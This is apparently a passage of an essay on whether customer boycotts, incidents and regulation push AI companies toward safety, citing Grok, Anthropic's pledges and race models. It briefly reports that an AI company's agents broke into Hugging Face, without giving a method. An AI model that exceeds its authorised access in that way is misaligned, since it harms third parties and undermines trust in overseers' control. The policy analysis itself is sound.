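In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared nearly naked. On 9 January 2026, after more than a week of outrage, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures, but it also let X charge for the ability to make them.

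Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, which could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

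The order of events suggests that government pressure caused the change, as does Musk's earlier refusal to give in to X's advertisers. A government can ban a product nationwide, which advertisers cannot do. Public anger still mattered because it gave officials a reason to act within days.

The change protected people from a serious harm, but blocking one kind of picture takes little staff time or computing power.

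### How incidents and boycotts might work together

Customers can't see how well a company controls its models, but they can understand news that its agents broke into another company. An incident can therefore provide the information that a safety boycott usually lacks. Bad news also costs a company more when its customers can easily leave.

Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious incident, and news of one would cost it $2 billion if customers can leave easily but only $200 million if they are locked in. Removing the risk is then worth up to $200 million a year in the first case and $20 million in the second. Customers' ability to leave can therefore raise safety spending even in years when nobody organises a boycott.

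But the company could try to hide incidents. If it expected to keep half of them secret, removing the risk would be worth $100 million a year instead of $200 million. Laws that force companies to disclose incidents would therefore strengthen pressure from customers.

The OpenAI, Character.AI and Grok cases all support the idea that a visible failure can lead to changes, but they offer almost no evidence that publicity worked because customers could leave. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the quarter of the incident, Character.AI turned users away, and X changed Grok under pressure from governments. Zoom's feature freeze is a better example of customer pressure because it came when large customers had begun to ban the product. A fair test would also have to include incidents that companies ignored.

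Even if the combination works, it depends on small failures coming before large ones. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but a company might get no such warning before a catastrophe.

Organisers can make better use of an incident if they have a safety demand ready. When the Hugging Face news broke, QuitGPT's most recent conditions did not include one. The most specific request came from Hugging Face, the victim. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Marcus did not call for his boycott until 9 September, 12 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run.

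## Whether a concession makes AI safer, and whether it lasts

A company can give in to its customers without making its AI safer. It may spend the promised money on its image, or quietly drop the promise later. By then the customers who asked for safety may have left, so nobody who still pays the company would complain. Even if the company keeps its promise, a careless rival may overtake it.

### Good deeds in press releases

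McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, tested whether companies respond to a boycott by publicising their good deeds. They used the American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that King also analysed. For each target, they searched two press release services for announcements of good deeds, such as disaster relief, school programmes or support for the arts. They counted any good deed, whether or not it was related to the boycott.

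The 168 targeted companies issued an average of 3.30 announcements of good deeds in the six months before a boycott became public and 4.31 in the six months after, an increase of 31 per cent. Large companies picked at random for comparison increased theirs by only 0.17. The increase was greater when newspapers covered the boycott more, and admired companies that already publicised many good deeds were especially likely to publicise more. Anthropic, whose reputation rests on safety, fits that description well.

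The later announcements were no more likely to involve a donation, and the sums were not significantly larger. But there were more announcements, so total giving may have risen, and McDonnell and King think that many of these activities cost companies real money. The publicity also seems to have helped the companies, since those that increased it were less likely to lose standing in *Fortune*'s reputation scores over the next two years.

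Companies that conceded to a boycott were as likely to increase their publicity as companies that refused, so image work doesn't seem to replace concessions. However, only about a quarter of the boycotts in King's data won a concession, so many campaigners got only announcements of good deeds.

An AI company can improve its image without starting any new work. Suppose it has 50 safety researchers, and campaigners ask it to "do more on safety". It puts the researchers in a new safety division with 30 people who fight payment fraud, 20 who keep the service online and 20 who handle privacy complaints, then announces that its safety staff has grown from 50 to 120. The company has met the demand as written, although everyone has the same job as before.

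A demand with a starting figure and a published list of projects would expose this. Campaigners can also ask where the extra staff came from. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that they came mainly from the teams that build its models. A company gives something up when it takes people off its main product, so the change is harder to fake than a new department name. Outsiders still don't know how many safety staff Anthropic had to begin with. Nolan describes recent criticism from safety researchers and a protest outside the company's headquarters, but no pressure from customers.

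### Promises that lapse

Meta, Facebook's parent company, cut back its safety work in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would end its program of paying outside fact-checkers in the United States, which began in late 2016, and let users attach corrections to posts instead. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech about immigration and gender. It would focus its automated filters on illegal and very serious material and mostly wait for user reports before acting on the rest. Zuckerberg said the old system had removed too many harmless posts.

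The announcement came 13 days before President Trump returned to office. Politicians had pushed Facebook in 2017 to expand its safety staff, but his incoming administration disliked content moderation. Advertisers did not prevent the change, and Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 16 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Meta kept its ban on Holocaust denial, one of the rules it adopted in the months after the 2020 advertiser boycott. A specific rule costs little to keep and would be embarrassing to repeal, while a company can let its moderation budget shrink without announcing it. Meta's fact-checking programme began before the boycott, so its end shows that safety work can lapse, but not how long boycotters' gains tend to last.

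AI companies have gone back on promises much sooner. The Future of Life Institute reports that four of them weakened pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind in effect dropped its pledge, and Meta weakened its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, who may judge it more harshly.

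A weaker promise also gives campaigners fewer grounds to accuse a company of breaking it. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the pledge to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for the company's reputation, because the public and perhaps regulators would have noticed. If a company has promised only to publish its reasoning, it can release the same model without breaking its word.

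Supporters of boycotts reply that organisers should ask for concessions that are difficult to reverse. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which it currently describes as non-binding. Large business customers that accept Anthropic's multi-year deals could go further by insisting on a right to leave if the safety share of computing power falls below an agreed level. They would keep that right after press coverage faded.

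### Racing with less careful rivals

Even a company that wants to keep its promise may fear falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of

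capability − safety

wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks that losing is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on

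safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Greater enmity makes disaster more likely. More teams can too, and so can better information about rivals, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it must give up to win.

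In this model, a boycott that makes only the leader more careful can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose customers persuade the leader to raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. The second team can now win with any level below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it overtakes the leader. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to about 50 per cent. A boycott of the second team would do better. If lost revenue slowed that team down and widened the gap to 0.4, the leader could choose 0.8 without being overtaken.

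This result depends on there being a single winner and on precautions always slowing companies down. AI companies have sold similar products side by side for years. The model also does not include customers.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that markets reward responsible development when customers can recognise a safe product and would themselves be harmed by an unsafe one. Liability law and regulation can supply some of the incentives that markets don't. Where law and regulation also fall short, each company may cut precautions even though all of them would be better off if none did.

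But Askell and colleagues do not think this outcome is inevitable. A company may prefer to be careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other, when they gain a lot from everyone's caution, and when they all lose badly if nobody is careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by exploiting a careful rival. Customers can change those last two conditions, because a buycott reduces what the careful company loses and a boycott reduces what the careless one gains.

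In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, using the logic of a race to explain why. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It still committed Anthropic to delaying highly capable models if the company was clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures. The race model would also predict more caution in both situations.

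The promise had been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund explain that an earlier version already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

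Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down alone anyway, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers this a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

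The delay is good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that markets reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but investors may have been reacting to rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend. And Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies worried some of their startup customers when they promised in September to slow the pace of development.

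Customers can also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can sell access to the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing. Suppose safety work adds $1 a month to the price of a $20 subscription. At the price elasticity of -4.6 estimated from card payments, a company that raised its price alone would lose about 23 per cent of its demand. It would lose much less if every rival also had to charge the extra dollar, but a free model from a developer with no safety team would stay free.

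DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish the weights of their models, received an F in the AI Safety Index. People who run a downloaded model may pay the developer nothing, so a boycott by them might not reduce its revenue. Mistral told Axios that businesses can add controls to suit their needs and that outsiders can examine an open model. This is a reasonable answer for a bank that wants to protect its clients, but a criminal can also modify the model to remove its safeguards.

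Amodei answers the race argument by saying that companies also compete to look responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost every time, those companies became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had mentioned it. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that benefits most from this theory, but Williams and Freund offer some independent support for it. They count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, though they also fear that companies will copy Anthropic's retreat.

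### Losing the customers who care

Albert Hirschman began thinking about exit and voice after he saw how badly Nigeria's railways performed despite competition from lorries for freight. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to lorries, and the railway could rely on the state to cover its losses. An AI company with generous investors could ignore a boycott in the same way.

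Suppose two companies each have 100 customers, 20 of whom care about safety. Company A behaves badly, and 15 of its 20 concerned customers move to Company B.

| | Customers | Who care about safety | Share who care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A before the boycott | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Company A afterwards | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Company B before the boycott | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Company B afterwards | 115 | 35 | 30% |

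The boycott has concentrated concerned customers at one company without changing their total number. Whether this helps depends on what share of a company's customers must be concerned to influence its managers. If managers do safety work when at least 15 per cent of their customers care about it, both companies did it before the boycott and only Company B does it afterwards. If the threshold is 25 per cent, neither company did it before and Company B now does. A boycott therefore does the most good when concerned customers are spread too thinly to influence any company, which is probably the usual situation in AI.

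Supporters can add that the people who left rewarded a safer rival. Company B has 15 per cent more revenue, and its managers know that it could lose nearly a third of its customers if it became careless. People who left ChatGPT for Claude gave Anthropic this kind of incentive, though many of them were reacting to a military contract. Former customers can also keep criticising Company A in public, and if they have said what would bring them back, its managers know how to recover 15 customers.

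The reply is less convincing for catastrophic risks. If Company A's model helps someone start an epidemic, Company B's customers will suffer as much as anyone else.

### What extra money buys

Spending more on safety sometimes makes AI safer. Anthropic (2026) says that its original policy pushed it to develop increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the whole set of safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Monitoring also needs steady funding, because a company that runs more AI agents has to check more of their work.

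One company can't solve some other problems just by spending more. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, nobody can currently meet the security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, and developers will probably need help from national security agencies to meet it. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A larger budget might pay for more trials, but it can't do much to speed up the cell growth they depend on.

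Returns to safety spending may also diminish. Suppose, using a made-up figure for illustration, that each doubling of safety spending removes a fifth of the remaining risk. In the earlier example, raising the safety share of computing power from 2 to 5 per cent would cost a company $300 million a year and cut the risk by about 26 per cent. Raising it to 20 per cent would cost $1.8 billion a year and cut the risk by about 52 per cent. The smaller increase would achieve half the reduction for a sixth of the cost, which is a reason for campaigners to ask for it, and a company is also more likely to agree to it.

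Some safety spending speeds up releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. If the company doubled the budget for those filters, it could release the models sooner. The public would then be safer than if Anthropic had released them with poor filters, but perhaps no safer than if it had kept waiting.

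Critics who expect AI to soon exceed human abilities think time matters more than money. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No company could grant its customers such a long slowdown on its own, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

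### Customer pressure and the law

The case for relying on customers instead of regulators is strongest when governments will not act. In February 2026, Anthropic complained that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. Customers can switch within days, without a majority in Congress, and can press a company from any country where it sells. They can also change their demands as the technology changes, while a law written for this year's models may fit next year's badly.

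A successful pressure campaign could delay regulation. In a 2019 study, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on environmental policy with American voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less interested in strict laws after learning that companies had taken modest voluntary steps, especially if the whole industry had joined in. A safety pledge signed by every leading AI company might have the same effect, and companies could offer one for that reason.

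People who see customer pressure as a route to regulation can cite the first safety frameworks. Anthropic published its policy voluntarily in 2023, and other companies followed. Williams and Freund report that the frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary practice shows legislators that a rule is workable and weakens the objection that companies can't afford to comply.

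A company that has made an expensive concession also gains a reason to want a law. If it spends $1.8 billion a year more on safety than its rivals do, a law that makes them spend as much would remove that disadvantage. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build more capable AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone together.

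The two views may both be right about different concessions. Modest pledges from the whole industry made people in the experiments lose interest in laws, while a costly concession from one company turns that company into a powerful supporter of regulation. Organisers who want a law could therefore press a single company hard and ask it to support a particular bill as part of the settlement. They would have to watch the company's lobbying and its executives' political donations as well as its safety budget.

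Regulation avoids several of the problems with customer pressure. It can bind careless rivals, including some developers of open-weight models, and it does not depend on which customers stay. It can also outlast public attention, as with the 20 years of security assessments required of Zoom. But political support for it can disappear too, as support for content moderation did in Washington between 2017 and 2025.
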